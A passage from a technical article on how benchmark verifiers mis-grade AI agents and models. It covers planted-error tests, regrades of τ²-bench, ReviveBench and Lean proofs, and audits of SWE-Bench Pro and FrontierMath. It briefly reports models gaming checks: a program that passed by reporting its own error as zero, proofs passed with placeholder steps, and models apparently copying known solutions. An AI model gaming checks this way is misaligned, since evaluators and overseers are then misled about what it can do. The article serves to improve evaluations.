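Messages that combined text with a tool call made up 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's runs. GPT-4.1 sent 29 such messages and o4-mini sent none. These messages rarely affect the customer, but counting runs with any violation gives them the same weight as a skipped identity check. o4-mini was the only model that changed accounts without first verifying the customer's identity, which it did seven times. Most people would probably consider those seven violations worse than Claude's 449 badly formed messages.

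Sharma and colleagues checked 13 reported violations by hand and found no false alarms. All 13 came from the telecom tasks and involved rules about the content and form of replies. The rule against combining text with a tool call belongs mainly to a different category, although a simple program could check it reliably.

### Bug or narrower definition?

Whether a corrupt success is a verifier error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If τ-bench tests whether the agent left the database in the right state, its verifier was mostly correct. Cao and colleagues keep the benchmark's own definition of success and add their requirements to it, so the original 79% and the stricter 58% can both be right. In the airline runs that Liu examined, by contrast, the verifier never applied its own rule.

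Running a benchmark's original grader again on the saved output is a practical way to check a recorded score. If the verdict changes, the recorded score was wrong by the benchmark's own standard. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) did this for 108 professional tasks and found contradictions in both directions, including recorded passes that the same grader scored at zero the second time. The paper also checked whether the agent's work was traceable, whether its final report was true and whether the agent could repeat the result. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes held up on regrading and met these three other conditions. The remaining 65 should not all be counted as grading errors, because a run can fail the other three conditions even when the verifier works correctly. On a second benchmark, unstable results were the main reason for rejecting a pass.

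By this standard, most corrupt successes reflect a narrow definition rather than a bug, but Cao and colleagues found a few exceptions. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could act. Some of these runs passed by accident. In other tasks, one part of the verifier accepted an alternative solution and another part penalised it for changing the database. A benchmark's developers would presumably want to fix both problems even if they cared only about the final result.

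The narrow definition still causes an error when someone uses the score as evidence of safety. The policy in the agent's instructions requires certain steps, but nobody wrote checks for them. A company that reads "79% success" as "79% of customers served according to policy" would be wrong by 21 points or more. Regrading with a verifier that runs the existing checks perfectly would not change the number unless someone first added the missing checks.

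### A grader with one favourite answer

Failure-First, a research project that tests how AI systems respond to harmful requests, describes an error in its own grading in an undated, self-published post. The case is small, but the post includes figures from before and after a regrade.

The project used a language model with only 1.7 billion parameters to sort responses into five categories, including full and partial compliance with a harmful request. Staff later tested the model on 20 responses whose correct categories they knew, and it got three right. It chose "partial" for 58% of its verdicts, including for clear refusals, harmless questions and incoherent text. Its output was always in the correct format, so the software that collected the verdicts reported no problem.

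The project had already used this grader to evaluate one of DeepSeek's models. It reported two figures, a strict rate that counted only full compliance and a broad rate that also counted partial compliance. Regrading 20 responses changed both:

| | Original grader | After regrading | 95% interval after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rate | 30% | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| Broad rate | 100% | 85% | 64% to 95% |

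The grader used the label "partial" too often, so the broad rate included refusals and made the model look too dangerous. The strict rate made it look too safe, because fully harmful answers had also been labelled partial. If the new labels are right, the grader correctly labelled fewer than half of the responses that complied in full. Someone who saw only the broad rate would have concluded that the grader was too severe and might not have looked for harmful answers it had underrated.

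The evidence has several weaknesses. Three correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy from 5% to 36%, so the sample doesn't support the project's claim that the grader did worse than random guessing among five categories, which would be right 20% of the time. The post gives the number of original responses as 40 in one place, but elsewhere describes ten scenarios run twice, which makes 20. People regraded only 14 of the 20 responses. Another small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, regraded the other six, and the post doesn't report its accuracy. The original grader was clearly unfit for the task, but the corrected rates are rough.

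A much larger study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), also found that safety results can depend on the choice of grader. It collected 60,112 scored responses from six leading models on tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An LLM judged whether a model had refused a request. Gringras found that a simpler verifier, which searches for typical refusal phrases, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. At least one of the two verifiers would therefore have led to wrong conclusions about which conditions make models less safe, though this comparison alone can't establish that the LLM was right.

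A test's question format can have a similar effect. Gringras put the same questions to models with and without a list of possible answers. A program extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice replies, and an LLM graded the free-text ones. Without the list, measured safety was 4.8 points higher on the bias test and 19.6 points higher on the sycophancy test. Because the question format and the verifier changed together, these gaps don't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require grading the same replies with both verifiers, or inserting known errors and counting how many each verifier finds.

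## Experiments that feed verifiers known errors

Finding a verifier's mistakes in stored outputs requires someone who can judge each output, but planting a known error avoids most of that work. The experimenter takes an output known to be correct, makes one change, and checks whether the verdict changes as it should. If the change deletes a required step, the verifier should reject the new version. Software engineers have used this method, called *mutation testing*, since the 1970s to check whether a program's tests catch bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) applies it to the verifier, which every test run uses without checking. The null agent that Jiang used on the robot benchmark is an extreme version, with every action missing.

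Deleting a step tests only whether the verifier can reject, so a verifier that rejected everything would score perfectly. Under strict scoring, the invented verifier whose pattern matches only single-digit step numbers rejects a perfect twelve-step protocol because it finds only nine steps. With step 11 deleted, it still finds nine and rejects the protocol again, this time correctly.

The mirror test makes a harmless change to the output, such as rewording a step or adding a blank line, and the verifier must still accept it. This measures sensitivity, while deletions measure specificity. Under strict scoring, an under-count therefore shows up only in the mirror test or when the verifier rejects the unchanged original.

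### Making sure the edit is what it seems

Both tests depend on the edit having the intended effect, which is hard to ensure in ordinary text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) built test cases by removing single facts from clinical notes. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models confirmed only 71. In most of the others, the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Protocols can have the same problem. If the instruction to centrifuge a sample also appears in the safety notes, a verifier that still reports the step as present after the deletion may be right.

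Rewording can also make a correct answer wrong. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) describes a test that replaced words in students' answers with synonyms. "The motor will go on" became "The alarm will go off", and the LLM grader marked the new answer wrong. The paper counts this as a false negative, but the new answer is wrong.

*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) generates such tests automatically and uses a panel of LLMs to check whether the type of edit suits the grading criterion, whether the new text contains the edit, and whether the expected result holds for that text. The first check matters because the same edit can be harmless under one criterion but not under another. For example, changing a summary's formatting doesn't make it less accurate, but may make it less professional.

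### Duplicate payments and extra form fields

With agents, the experimenter can often check an edit by looking at the data the agent changed. Abrich (2026) did this for two benchmarks in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as those for payments and music, and WorkArena has agents fill in business forms in a browser.

Abrich edited the benchmarks' own reference solutions to introduce errors. Some edits left work out or got it wrong, for example by claiming success without doing anything, skipping the last change to the data or leaving a form field empty. Others added unrequested actions, by repeating the last action or filling in an extra field. A separate *end-state check* inspected the saved data before the verifier graded the run. Abrich counted a pass as a false positive only if this check confirmed the error.

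| Edit | Runs | Rejected | Passed, no error confirmed | Passed, error confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld: missing or wrong work | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| AppWorld: last action repeated | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| WorkArena: missing or wrong work | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| WorkArena: extra field filled in | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

In each of the nine WorkArena passes in the third row, the empty field's default was already the value the task required, so the saved record was correct. Without the end-state check, these passes would look like omissions the verifier had missed. In the 33 unconfirmed AppWorld passes, repeating the action made no further change to the database.

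The confirmed errors have simple causes. One AppWorld task requires the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The edited run includes a second request to one of them. AppWorld's tests match each request to a person but don't count the requests, so the duplicate passes. WorkArena has a script that records when an agent changes a field outside the task, but it stores the record in the web page. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the record before the verifier reads it.

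Abrich requires a repaired verifier to reject the faulty run and still accept its correct partner. Without the second condition, a verifier that rejected everything would count as repaired. For AppWorld, Abrich added a check on the number of new records. It rejected all six duplicates and accepted the six correct runs, along with all 13 earlier agent runs on these tasks that the original tests had passed. For WorkArena, with the note stored outside the page, the verifier rejected all 12 faulty runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

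The study provides little evidence about under-counting, because its correct runs mostly follow the reference solutions. The verifiers might still reject an agent that did the same work another way. The results also can't show how common either loophole is, since Abrich chose the edits after reading the verifiers' code. The 168 rejections amount to far fewer than 168 independent tests, because AppWorld builds several tasks from each template, and tasks from the same template almost always got the same verdict.

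### Adding checks one at a time

Developers also use verifiers to train models, rewarding a model whenever its output passes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested such verifiers by *fuzzing*, or running them on many automatically generated inputs. Ray wrote deliberately weak verifiers for maths answers, short programs and *tool calls* (the structured commands an agent uses to operate software), then strengthened them step by step. At each step, Ray ran the tool-call verifier on 500 incorrect calls.

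| Check added | Incorrect tool calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 of 500 |
| Tool name is right | 374 |
| Values are right | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| Nothing but the call itself | 0 |

For maths, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced false positives from 100 out of 120 to 28, and comparing numbers more strictly removed the rest. The first code verifier accepted a program that only printed the expected text. Checking the program's return value reduced false positives from 55 out of 100 to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced them to zero.

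The counts in the table fall in steps of about 62 (an eighth of 500) or a multiple of it, and Ray lists eight kinds of error for tool calls, so each new check seems to have eliminated one or more kinds completely. The percentages therefore depend on how many examples of each kind Ray generated, and we can't use them to predict how often a real model's errors would pass.

All 500 tool calls were wrong, so a verifier that never accepted anything would also have produced the final result of zero. Ray warns that a stricter verifier is not always better. For example, an existing program in the study, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 incorrect tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them. In a small test, a strict code verifier rejected all 16 incorrect programs and accepted all four correct ones. Four is too few to rule out that it would wrongly reject almost half of correct programs.

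### Correct answers that end in a full stop

A much larger test does the reverse for maths, giving verifiers correct answers that they should accept. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a space, so any rejection was an error and nobody had to judge the results. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers, including two configurations of the same library, Math-Verify. The table covers only the types of rewriting that each verifier is meant to handle.

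| Verifier | Accepted | Wrongly rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up program from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Three-stage comparison with the algebra library SymPy | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, default | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

Xin found that spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections by the default version of Math-Verify. It accepted `\frac{1}{2}`, which is ½ in LaTeX, the notation models usually use for formulas, but rejected `\frac{1}{2}.` with a full stop at the end. Earlier work had found that one evaluation program accepted about 94% of answers, and had instead attributed the rejections to the difficulty of reading LaTeX.

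The SymPy verifier never rejected a correct answer that it could parse, but it crashed or gave no verdict on about one in eight correct answers. Fixing these failures requires a better parser, while fixing the Math-Verify errors requires removing stray characters before the comparison. Xin also tested the SymPy verifier with answers that were off by one. It rejected all of them for values below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upward, because it allows an error of 0.01%.

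An evaluator can't use these percentages as the sensitivity when correcting a score, because models don't use all the rewritten formats equally often. A rewritten answer can prove that a bug exists, but the bug's effect on a score depends on how often each model uses the format that triggers it.

Formatting causes many wrong rejections in real outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. Differences in language, formatting or notation were the most common reason for these wrong rejections.

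### Verifiers written by language models

People increasingly use language models to write verifiers. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 agent tasks and ran those verifiers on 4,993 test cases. Of these, 1,566 are valid solutions: a reference solution for each task, 840 versions with cosmetic changes and 504 that reach the goal in another way. The 3,427 invalid solutions include 999 that lack part of the required work, others with subtler errors and some that try to trick the verifier.

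Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions on an average task but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. Yin and colleagues also separate wrong rejections from cases with no decision, such as a crash or a timeout. The distinction matters for these two models, whose verifiers accepted nearly the same number of the 1,566 valid solutions:

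| Author of the verifiers | Accepted | Wrongly rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,012 | 545 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 997 | 325 | 244 |

GPT-6 Astra's verifiers nearly always ran but often applied the wrong rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro's verifiers applied the wrong rules less often but failed to reach a decision on 16% of valid solutions.

GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted 69% of the reference solutions and 68% of the cosmetic variants, but only 57% of the alternative solutions. About 93% of the wrong rejections by GPT-6 Astra's verifiers came from those that rejected every solution to their task, valid or not. These verifiers would score perfectly in an experiment that only deleted required steps, because every solution in it should be rejected.

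One verifier checked a banking agent's actions against a list of permitted tools. The list omitted a tool for looking up a customer's past disputes, which the task allows, and the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because they used it. GPT-6 Astra had tried the verifier on its own solution, but that solution didn't use the missing tool, so it couldn't have exposed the omission. The test failed anyway because the model had used up its allowance for running code, and the model submitted the verifier without ever seeing it accept a solution.

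Running a known correct solution would catch such a verifier. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, discarded every model-written set of code tests that rejected a program known to be correct. Before this filtering, the tests rejected 58% to 92% of correct programs, depending on the model; afterwards, they rejected 5% or less. Only 5% to 39% of the test sets passed the filter. Of the weakest model's remaining sets, 43% were vacuous. Finding those requires planted errors, because a test that checks nothing also accepts every correct program.

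### Omissions that LLM graders overlook

LLM graders can have the opposite weakness and fail to notice that something is missing. Chen and colleagues found that models reviewing an answer key noticed a planted wrong entry six to seven times as often as a planted omission, which requires the reviewer to think of the missing entry.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from maths solutions and asked four small models whether the answer followed. The models accepted 78% to 99% of the damaged solutions and wrongly rejected at most 3.3% of the intact ones. Accepting a damaged solution is defensible, though, because a reader can often infer the missing step, and the models were not asked whether every step was there. The result suggests that a verifier asked for an overall verdict may not flag a missing step.

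Fox and colleagues asked graders to compare a clinical note with a transcript of the consultation and find problems such as missing facts. Across eight versions of the grader, notes with an added or altered fact scored below the correct version in 79% to 94% of pairs. Notes with a missing fact scored below it in 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several gradings did not help much.

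Detection improved when the grader first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods still found only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of correct notes. The rubric in a protocol test already lists the required steps, so grading with it should be easier than grading that requires the grader to make its own list.

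An LLM grader can accept incomplete work even when it has a correct answer for comparison. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes coding benchmarks built from software changes at Meta. The grader compares an agent's change with the one Meta's engineers adopted and scores it out of 100, with a pass mark between 60 and 80. The researchers gave it several planted submissions for 142 tasks. It passed all of the engineers' own changes and none of the submissions that consisted of comments, padding or the solution to another task. It also passed 8% to 28% of the submissions that contained only the first half of the files the engineers changed. Some of those passes may have been fair, since the missing files may not have mattered for the task as described.

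Human reviewers of the same benchmarks found errors in the other direction. Three engineers rated 58 of the grader's verdicts and judged five to be wrong. In all five, the grader had failed agents for not guessing details of the engineers' version that the task description left out. The planted submissions could not have revealed this because the only correct one was identical to the grader's reference, which is the easiest version of the mirror test.

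### Faults that nobody thought to plant

If a verifier gives even one wrong verdict on a case whose correct answer is certain, it has a bug. Passing every case is much weaker evidence that the verifier works, because the test covers only the kinds of error that the experimenter planted.

*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) feeds known errors to a benchmark for GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The benchmark runs each kernel on a few random inputs and compares the results with a reference, allowing for small numerical differences. Du and colleagues used 124 rules to insert faults into correct kernels. For 7,384 of these faults, they proved that some valid input would expose the error.

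The benchmark's check missed 16.9% of the faults overall, but the rate varied widely by type. It missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and 78.6% of faults that reduced numerical precision. Someone who planted only a few arithmetic faults would conclude that the check worked well. In one task, the correct results are so close to zero that a kernel returning only zeros passes, and testing with more random inputs of the same kind would not catch it.

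Harsher inputs would catch more faults, but they can also make a verifier reject correct work. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published fuzzing method that used much larger numbers, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times because rounding errors had grown beyond the permitted difference. Here too, the faulty version has to be tested alongside its correct partner, or the extra rejections look like an improvement.

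Planted tests of the same software can also give different results. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct answers in Ray's experiment, but its default configuration rejected a fifth of the harmless rewrites in Xin's audit. The two studies used different formats, and Ray's results alone gave no reason to suspect a problem with full stops.

The danger is greatest when the same person writes the verifier and designs the planted errors, because both then depend on the same assumptions about what outputs look like. For example, an author who expects short protocols could delete and reword steps in hundreds of five-step examples. The verifier would classify every example correctly, because the single-digit pattern fails only from step 10 onward.

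## What happened to scores when verifiers were corrected

After a verifier is fixed, someone has to regrade the stored outputs and decide whether to replace the published scores. τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, has a command that replays old conversations and scores them with the current verifier. Liu ran it on public files with four versions of the software, and combined old and new code with old and new task data to see whether the code or the data caused each change in score.

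### Three regrades of τ²-bench

In release 1.0.1, the developers corrected the grading code for the banking tasks and warned in the changelog that banking scores from before and after were not comparable. They expected scores only to rise, except that one corrected entry in the answer key could turn a pass into a fail. In the five submissions that Liu regraded, no pass became a fail, and every change came from the corrected code. Liu's score for Claude Opus 4.5 matched the official 24.74%, so the regrading appears to have been accurate.

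On the full leaderboard of 17 submissions, the fix reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth, which probably accounts for most of these reversals. The old verifier had evidently rejected more correct work from Gemini than from the submissions ranked near it.

The airline tasks changed with less notice. Release 1.0.0 altered the success criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks but left the database and the airline's policy unchanged. The changelog lists the changes but has no warning that old and new scores are not directly comparable. Liu applied the new criteria to four older files containing 800 conversations, which changed 77 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The changes in the models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

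The new airline criteria may well be better, since many of the original tasks had known errors. But comparing a regraded file with one that still has its old score is misleading, because the two models had to meet different requirements.

The regrade itself went wrong in the telecom tasks. In these tasks, the customer also has tools, for example to change settings on a phone. In "solo mode" there is no simulated customer, and the agent uses those tools itself. The regrading command identifies solo mode by checking for one agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt their environments without the customer's tools.

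Every replayed call to a missing tool returned a "not found" message. Release 1.0.1 had made the replay more lenient so that old files could still be graded after the tools changed. The command therefore printed a warning for each failed call, continued, and graded a final state without the changes those calls had originally made. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file from the agent with the expected name kept its original score, which confirms that the name check was the cause.

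Anyone who knew the old score would notice the 82-point fall, but a reader who didn't could believe that 0.17 was a weak model's result on a hard test. A volunteer has written a fix for the name check, but the maintainers had not adopted it by 3 November 2026.

### Correct work that ReviveBench rejected

Regrading a public leaderboard can reveal only the bugs that survived until publication. ReviveBench's developers kept a log of the bugs they found while building and auditing the software-revival benchmark. Besides the 24 defects that caused correct work to be rejected, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* lists two that allowed incorrect work to pass. The log is useful because it shows what changed the developers' minds after they had, in nearly every case, first blamed the model.

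In some of the benchmark's tasks, an agent writes a program, such as a circuit simulator or an accounting system, from a specification. Hidden verifiers then compare the program's results with reference answers. The developers had tested these verifiers on their own reference programs, which passed. They later solved every case using the method the specification prescribes and measured the accuracy of the results. Four of the permitted error margins were too tight for that method, so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed. The developers deleted one case because they could not show that its threshold was achievable.

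Other defects became apparent because several models gave the same answer, which the verifier marked wrong. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference, which included a scale factor that the specification never defined. In an industrial-control task, three models wrote identical logs in which events happened one cycle earlier than in the reference. The models were right, and the reference contradicted a worked example in the task's specification. Testing the verifier on the reference program could not have exposed this error, because that program had also generated the expected answers.

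The reference can be right even when several models agree on a different answer. In one task, four models gave the same area for a shape, but the reference area was different and correct. The shape's outline crossed itself, and the program that generated the reference repaired the outline before measuring it. The grading program did not, so the benchmark used two definitions of area. Models can also make the same mistake, so the developers treat agreement only as a reason to investigate.

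Repeated failures by a single model also pointed to verifier defects. Claude Opus 5 scored 29 out of 31 on a computer-aided design task at each of five reasoning-effort settings, and always failed the same two operations. Verifier defects caused both failures, and after the fix the model scored 31 at every setting. Because it had already reached the maximum at the lowest setting, the task was almost useless for measuring the value of more effort, although the uncorrected scores had seemed to leave room for improvement.

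One of the two defects that let bad work pass was a rounding problem. A task counted as fully solved if at least 90% of the cases passed, which meant 12 of the 13 circuit designs, so a submission could get full marks even if the verifier had proved one of its circuits wrong. The other defect was in the fluid-dynamics task that did not require a numerical solver. A 134-line program passed every check by copying formulas from the specification and reporting its own error as zero. The verifier relied on that reported value, although it could have calculated the error from the program's output. The developers withdrew an earlier claim about what the task demonstrated.

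The ratio of 24 to 2 may understate how often the verifiers were too lenient, because people investigate surprising failures but have no obvious reason to recheck a pass. The number of defects also isn't an error rate, since one defect may affect a single case or a whole task. The developers regraded the stored outputs when a fix left the specification unchanged, and reran the models when a fix added information to it.

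### Incomplete proofs and an incomplete recheck

The original verifier in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) passed incomplete proofs. The study tested whether models prove more theorems when they see their failed attempt or when they start afresh. The models wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a missing step and prints a warning, not an error, but the original verifier did not recognise this warning. The corrected verifier looks for the word between backticks, as Lean prints it in the warning.

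Li and Li rechecked 3,197 passes and overturned 224 of them, or 7%. All 224 came from one of the two models, Qwen3.6-27B. Only seven came from prompts that displayed the failed proof, while at least 141 came from prompts that contained nothing from the earlier attempt. Another 45 came from a pool of fresh attempts that served as a secondary check.

The bug had made fresh attempts look better than they were compared with repairing a failed proof. Correcting it narrowed the gap slightly but did not give repair an advantage. In the corrected results, Qwen solved 45 of 167 problems with fresh attempts and 40 when it saw the failed proof and its error message.

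Li and Li had to resume 11 of the runs as well as regrade them. In these runs, the model kept trying until a proof passed, so a false pass had ended the run early. Li and Li recorded the false pass as a failure and continued each run from that point. The same problem would arise in any evaluation where the verifier's result determines whether the model gets another attempt.

The first recheck missed more than half of the passes in the released data. Its script selected records by a field name that one group of files did not use, and it skipped those files without reporting an error, so it had the same weakness as a verifier that misses steps. Li and Li noticed this and resubmitted all 7,217 passes, from 33 files and with both field names. None of the verdicts changed. Comparing the number of records checked with the number of passes on file would have revealed the omission.

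Another fault made the verifier reject every proof for 30 of the 167 problems. Their statements use a notation for sums that the current version of Lean's mathematics library no longer accepts, so all 6,360 attempts by the two models failed with the same error. These problems were in the test because Li and Li had selected problems that models rarely solved. A problem that no model can pass looks very hard, so selecting for difficulty tends to bring in problems with verifier faults. Li and Li kept the 30 problems but report that their conclusions about single repair attempts hold without them. Removing them would raise Qwen's success rate with fresh attempts from 27% to 33%.

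### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

Verifier faults can be common enough to make a whole benchmark unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. In each task, a model has to make a change that the developers of a real software project once made, and the verifier runs hidden tests on the result. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

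OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks:

- AI agents with access to each project's code ran the tests and studied the failed attempts, several times per task. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark).
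- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

OpenAI sorts the faults into four types. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, some instructions omit a requirement that the tests enforce, and other instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour. These three faults can fail a model that followed its instructions. The fourth is a test that checks too little, which lets incomplete work pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. Subtracting these figures from each review's total of faulty tasks leaves 24.7% and 23.3%, so both reviews suggest that about a quarter of the tasks can fail correct work.

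Other accounts are broadly consistent with this. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a check of the whole benchmark that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. Some tests required the exact class names that the original programmers had chosen. *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, a blog post by the software company Faros AI, reports that the most common fault was hidden tests stricter than the task.

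Models must have passed some of the tasks whose tests can reject correct solutions, so these faults don't simply lower every score by a quarter. If those tests rejected every correct solution, no model could score above about 77%, but the best pass rate was 80.3%. A strict test may accept one correct solution and reject another, or a model may have memorized the original solution.

Some evidence suggests that models did know the solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, about SWE-Bench Pro's predecessor, reports that models were more likely to pass underspecified tests if they had seen the problems in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Strict tests lower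 scores and copied solutions raise them, so nobody can work out a corrected score from the share of broken tasks.

OpenAI says such results inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. It warns that flawed evaluations risk "misrepresenting safety cases", the arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It does not identify any decision that the SWE-Bench Pro scores affected. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but retracted that recommendation after the audit.

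FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems from the research group Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems themselves. The June 2026 revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

Audits of tasks can miss faults too. OpenAI's reviewers examined only the 286 flagged tasks, and "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of them. A filter that flags so few sound tasks has probably missed some broken ones. Epoch AI's early estimate of the error rate in FrontierMath was much too low. When *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* appeared, the group knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. By May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and the revision a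 month later put the share with errors at 42%.

### How far scores and rankings moved

The table compares the corrections, along with Liu's regrade of the airline agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Liu's ranking figures are counts of pairs of submissions or runs.

| Correction | Scores | Rankings | Old figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench banking | Rose or stayed the same | 4 of 136 pairs changed order | Developers published scores from before and after |
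| τ²-bench airline | −7 to +2.5 points | Two models swapped places | No warning about comparability |
| HAL airline, Generalist agent | +13 points on 41 tasks | 48 of 351 pairs changed order | Still on the leaderboard, with a note |
| ReviveBench design task | From 29 to 31 out of 31 | Five settings remained tied | Corrected |
| Lean proofs | 224 of 3,197 passes overturned | No advantage for repair | Corrected |
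| SWE-Bench Pro | No corrected scores | Unknown | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| FrontierMath | Rose | Mostly the same | Epoch AI keeps both versions |

The FrontierMath scores and rankings here come from a secondary source, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). Most agents also scored higher after a revision of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a command line. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports fixes to 28 of its 89 tasks. The largest gain it reports is 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold.

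Changes in ranking seem to depend more on how unevenly an error affects the models than on its size. The FrontierMath revision corrected or removed two fifths of the problems, and the order of the models hardly changed. HAL's error mostly affected one scaffold, and correcting it reversed 14% of the pairs, compared with 3% for the banking fix. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and people are more likely to write about corrections that changed something.

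Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records two smaller corrections from January 2026. The grader for one problem was faulty, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved it. The other fault was in a problem statement, so Epoch AI reran that problem for every model that had scored above 10%, and only two solved it. Each problem is worth about two percentage points on this 48-problem test. Models at or below 10% were not rerun, so their scores could still be up to two points too low.

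Before publishing *We Fixed the Scorer First*, a study of AI code review, Kwon (2026) found that the original hand scoring had counted six claims in four runs with empty answers, built a new scorer, and measured every result again.

Public leaderboards are harder to correct because they combine results from many dates. τ²-bench now shows results before and after release 2.0.0 on separate tabs, with a warning not to compare them. HAL has added notes beside unchanged scores. Most of the entries on the VLA-Arena robot leaderboard probably still come from the old verifier.

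## How to audit a verifier and redo the results

Finding a verifier bug takes the least work before the evaluation, when there are no scores to correct. An evaluator can test the verifier first on outputs whose correct verdict is certain, then on real ones.

| What the verifier grades | Correct result | What a wrong result points to |
|---|---|---|
| A reference solution for every task | Every required step found | Missed steps or a faulty answer key |
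| A null agent's record | No steps and no violations, with few exceptions | Credit or blame for doing nothing |
| The reference solution with one step deleted | Only that step missing | A step the verifier never checks |
| The reference solution, reworded or reformatted | Every required step found | Dependence on wording or layout |
| Real outputs, both passes and failures | The verdict of someone who has read them | Faults that nobody thought to plant |

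Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and the right response is to change nothing, so a null agent should pass them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Evaluators should work out in advance which tasks a null agent ought to pass, and publish its score beside the models' scores.

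Deleting steps is most useful when the verifier gives a verdict on each step. A protocol with 12 required steps yields 12 faulty versions, each with a different step missing. A verifier with the invented single-digit pattern would correctly fail all 12 versions, but its step-by-step verdicts would mark steps 10, 11 and 12 as missing every time. The test set should also include the longest protocol and every output format that the tested models use.

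These tests are worth repeating whenever someone changes the verifier. Jiang recommends running the null agent automatically after every change, which requires only an ordinary processor.

A language model can also look for mismatches between a task's instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and computing environment. Tu and colleagues used five models to audit 50 bioinformatics tasks for under $15 and found 83% of the issues that experts had identified. On another benchmark, the developers confirmed 12 defects that several rounds of human review had missed. An expert still has to check each finding, since some of the issues that only the models reported may be false alarms.

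Reading outputs by hand has to wait until a small pilot run has produced some. The person reading them should judge each output before seeing the verifier's verdict. Zhu and colleagues also suggest checking the pilot for odd patterns, such as easy tasks that every agent fails.

### What to record during the run

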